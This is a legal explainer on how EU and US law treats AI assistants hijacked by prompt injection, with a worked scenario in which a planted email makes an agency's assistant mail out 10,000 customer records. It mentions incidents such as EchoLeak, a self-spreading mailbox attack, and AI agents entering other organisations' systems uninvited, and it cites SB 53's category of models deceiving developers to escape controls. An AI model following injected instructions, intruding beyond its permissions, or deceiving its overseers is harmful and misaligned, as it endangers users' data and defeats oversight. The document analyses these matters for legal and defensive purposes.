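The EU's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Article 55, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu as *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires providers to test their models against attacks, reduce systemic risks, and protect each model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. These duties have applied since August 2025, with a transition period for older models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

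The cybersecurity duty covers the model and the computers it runs on, so it does little to protect a user's mailbox. A thief can steal a connector's access token without touching either. The duty to reduce systemic risks could matter more, because the definition of systemic risk covers harm that can spread at scale. One leaked mailbox would be unlikely to qualify, but an attack might qualify if it spread from one mailbox to the next, as Radware suggested ZombieAgent could.

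It is also unclear whether a leak counts as a serious incident. The definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), includes deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a large leak could fall under the last category. DLA Piper reports that companies have criticised the definition as vague. The Commission has drafted guidance on it, but Freshfields notes that the draft concerns high-risk systems and does not address the reporting duty in Article 55.

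A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, including a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but must still obey the Act.

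Article 15 deals with attacks more directly, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must make these systems resilient to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the output. This would cover a job applicant who hides an instruction to the model in his CV. Providers also have at most 15 days to report a serious incident, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.

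EU legislators have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A general office assistant isn't high-risk just because it can read mail. But an employer who starts using one to screen applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties.

### What the Commission has asked AI companies

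The Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers about the security of their models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Press reports sometimes combine the two, so the figure of 30 doesn't show how many companies had to answer questions about security.

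The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Both had told the Commission about their agents' attacks on other companies before disclosing the attacks publicly, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

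By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies. If the replies are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself. A request is not a finding that a company broke the law. These requests concerned the models' safety more than the protection of customers' mail.

### Installed software and the Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required manufacturers of connected hardware and software to report severe incidents that affect a product's security and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident.

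The reporting deadline is counted from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The Commission considers a manufacturer aware once a first assessment has made it reasonably certain that the problem exists. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the official reporting platform doesn't record this moment, so a company must be able to prove from its own records when it became aware.

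The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it. This partly addresses the complaint that providers repair flaws without telling anyone. But the manufacturer must report a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. If Microsoft was right that EchoLeak affected no customers, it would not have had to report the flaw as actively exploited even if the rule had applied in 2025.

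Whether the regulation covers an assistant depends partly on whether people install it. Heuking (2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidance, the regulation covers applications installed on a phone or computer but generally not software used only through a browser. Codex on a programmer's computer would be covered, and Claude's Chrome extension probably would be too, because users install it. A website offering the same model might not be covered.

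The regulation also covers a manufacturer's own online service if the installed product needs that service to perform one of its functions. ChatGPT's phone app depends on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI might have to report an exploited flaw in those servers even if the victims used ChatGPT in a browser. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. A separate EU directive, NIS2, requires larger cloud companies to manage security risks and report significant incidents.

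From 11 December 2027, when most of the regulation starts to apply, a manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Until then, a manufacturer that misses a reporting deadline breaks the law but does not risk this fine.

From that date, manufacturers must also sell their products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, based on an assessment of the risks. Regulators are more likely to apply this rule to specific, repeatable attacks, such as the forged click in Claude's Chrome extension, but neither they nor the courts have decided this yet. If they treated every model's general weakness to planted text as a known vulnerability, no company could lawfully sell an agent that reads mail.

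### Consumer protection and breach laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on data protection. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. A provider would deceive customers if it advertised that its assistant never sends mail without approval while knowing that it sometimes does. Poor security can also be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A zero-click attack fits this test better than one that requires the user to paste a stranger's prompt, because the user has less chance to avoid it.

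On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began in the summer. In mid-October, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas covered security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies. The FTC would need both kinds of information to compare what the companies promised with what they did.

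The FTC had not said whether its inquiry had found any violations when *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) was published. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. States have their own consumer protection laws, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under them in October, a month before California's suit.

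Every state also has a law on data breaches. These laws typically cover a person's name only when it is leaked with data a thief could use, such as a social security number, a driving licence number or the details needed to take money from a bank account. A mailbox can hold years of private messages without any of these. If an assistant leaked only a user's messages about her divorce, many states would not require anyone to tell her.

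California's list is longer and includes medical information, passport numbers, and email addresses with their passwords. Since January 2026, a business there has had to tell the people affected within 30 days of discovering a breach. If it notifies more than 500 residents, it must also send a copy of the notice to the attorney general within 15 days. A company that holds the data on another's behalf must tell the owner immediately.

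### Laws about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the best-known American AI safety laws, but it hardly touches the security of connected accounts. It applies to developers of the most powerful models, who must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

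- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

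Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. A leaked mailbox meets neither test, and an attack on a million mailboxes would be reportable only if it hurt people or caused enormous losses. The law requires large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but those measures protect the company's technology rather than its customers' mail.

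New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws concern critical harm, so a developer might meet both reporting requirements without ever disclosing a theft of customer data.

The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 adds no enforceable duty. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes the House speaker calling its commitments voluntary, while President Trump called it "morally" binding. If a company falsely advertised that it was keeping those commitments, the FTC might still treat the claim as deceptive.

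The table lists the main binding rules. Where a fine has two limits, the higher one applies. Fines given as percentages are based on worldwide annual turnover.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duty | Applies from | Maximum fine or other sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 32 to 34 | Controllers and, in part, processors | Suitable security; notice of breaches | May 2018 | €10 million or 2% |
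| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Testing, cybersecurity and incident reports | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Resilience to attacks | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of connected products | Reports within 24 and 72 hours; notice to users | September 2026 | €15 million or 2.5%, from December 2027 |
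| FTC Act, Section 5 | Most businesses | No unfair or deceptive practices | Long established | An order, then fines for breaking it |
| California's breach law | Businesses that hold residents' data | Notice within 30 days | Deadline since January 2026 | Claims for damages |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Reports of critical safety incidents | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
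| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Standards and guidance

The best-known technical advice on assistants is voluntary, but it can have legal effects. A customer can write it into a contract, and a regulator deciding whether security was adequate may consider what experts recommended at the time.

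OWASP publishes two lists of the main security risks, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. Prompt injection is first on the list for applications. The list for agents, published in December 2025, starts with attackers changing an agent's goal and also includes misused tools, excessive privileges and poisoned memory. Both lists suggest remedies. OWASP does not certify products, so a vendor's claim to "cover the OWASP Top 10" may rest only on the vendor's own assessment.

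In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to identify agents and control what they may do. Its February 2026 concept paper covers questions such as how an organisation can give an agent its own identity and trace its actions to the person who authorised them. The paper proposes a project and contains no requirements. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises giving a model no more privileges than the author of the text it is reading, but it can't fine a company for ignoring this advice. Joint guidance on agents from several national cyber agencies is also advisory.

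The authorisation rules in MCP are more precise. Since June 2025, a server has had to check that each access token was issued for that server, and it must not pass the assistant's token on to another service. This prevents a token meant for one server from being used on another. The November 2025 version also recommends, over open registration, that an assistant identify itself with a web address its developer controls, so that a server can check which developer the assistant comes from.

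Developers can test their software against these rules, but no public authority checks compliance. Authorisation is also optional in the standard. The rules don't stop prompt injection, because an assistant following injected instructions still presents a valid token.

Outside auditors do check compliance with some more general standards. ISO/IEC 27001 covers how a company manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how it manages AI. SOC 2 reports, common in the United States, describe an accountant's examination of a company's controls. These audits can show that a provider reviews access and handles incidents as it claims. They don't necessarily show that anyone tested whether the assistant could be hijacked, and they may not cover every feature, so a customer should check whether the audit covered connectors and agents.

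### Who must act when 10,000 records leak?

Suppose an Irish travel agency gives its staff an assistant that can search customer records and send mail. On Monday, a planted email makes the assistant send 10,000 records to an attacker. Each contains a customer's name, address, travel dates and passport number, and 600 of the customers live in California. The assistant's provider discovers the leak on Thursday morning and tells the agency at noon.

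The agency is the controller, so it has to report to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Guidance from European regulators treats a controller as aware of a breach once its processor has informed it, so the 72 hours end at noon on Sunday. If an employee had recognised the leak on Monday, the 72 hours would have started then. The agency can send what it knows by Sunday and add details later.

| Who must tell | Whom | By when | How certain is the duty? |
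|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The agency | Without undue delay | Clear |
| Agency | Data Protection Commission | Noon on Sunday | Clear |
| Agency | All 10,000 customers | Without undue delay | Very likely, because passport numbers help identity thieves |
| Agency | The 600 Californians, then the state's attorney general | 30 days from discovery, then 15 more for the attorney general | Clear if the agency does business in California |
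| Provider | National response team, ENISA and affected users | 24 and 72 hours for the authorities; no fixed deadline for users | Depends on whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers the assistant |
| Provider | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | Unclear, and only if the provider also supplies a model with systemic risk |

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require anyone to report the leak, since it caused no deaths, injuries or losses on the scale those laws describe. If an OpenAI agent had entered the agency's systems uninvited during a test, as one entered Australia's Medicare portal, the agency would still have to assess and report the breach of its customers' data. But the agency would not have chosen OpenAI as its processor, and OpenAI could not rely on the agency's instructions to explain what its agent did.

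The regulator will probably start with the travel agency, because it chose the assistant and its permissions. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. The travel agency would therefore have to explain why the assistant could see passport numbers, retrieve 10,000 records at once and send them without anyone's approval, and the fact that the model was deceived would not explain that.

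The provider has its own security duty under Article 32. Its position would be weak if it had known about this attack for months without fixing the vulnerability, or if the product sent mail without approval even though the agency had turned on the approval requirement. Its position would be stronger if the agency had turned off a safeguard despite a clear warning.

Customers can also claim damages under Article 82 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). If the agency and the provider are both responsible, a customer can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover a share from the other. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 might be suitable compensation for losing control of personal data taken from Facebook. At that rate, 10,000 successful claims would cost €1 million.

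A processor is liable for damages only if it broke one of its own duties or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. The agency could argue that it asked the assistant to answer customers' mail and never instructed it to send records to a stranger. The provider could reply that it ran the software as the agency had configured it, and that the attacker caused the transfer. Both arguments are plausible. No court or regulator appears to have decided whether a hijacked assistant acts outside the controller's instructions, or how much resistance to prompt injection Article 32 requires.

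The EU's new product liability rules cover only some of the harm an AI agent can cause. They apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and they let a private person claim compensation for damage caused by a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Someone whose family photographs an agent wiped could use them, because they cover destroyed data. They don't cover a leak in itself, so people whose personal data leaked would normally have to rely on the GDPR.
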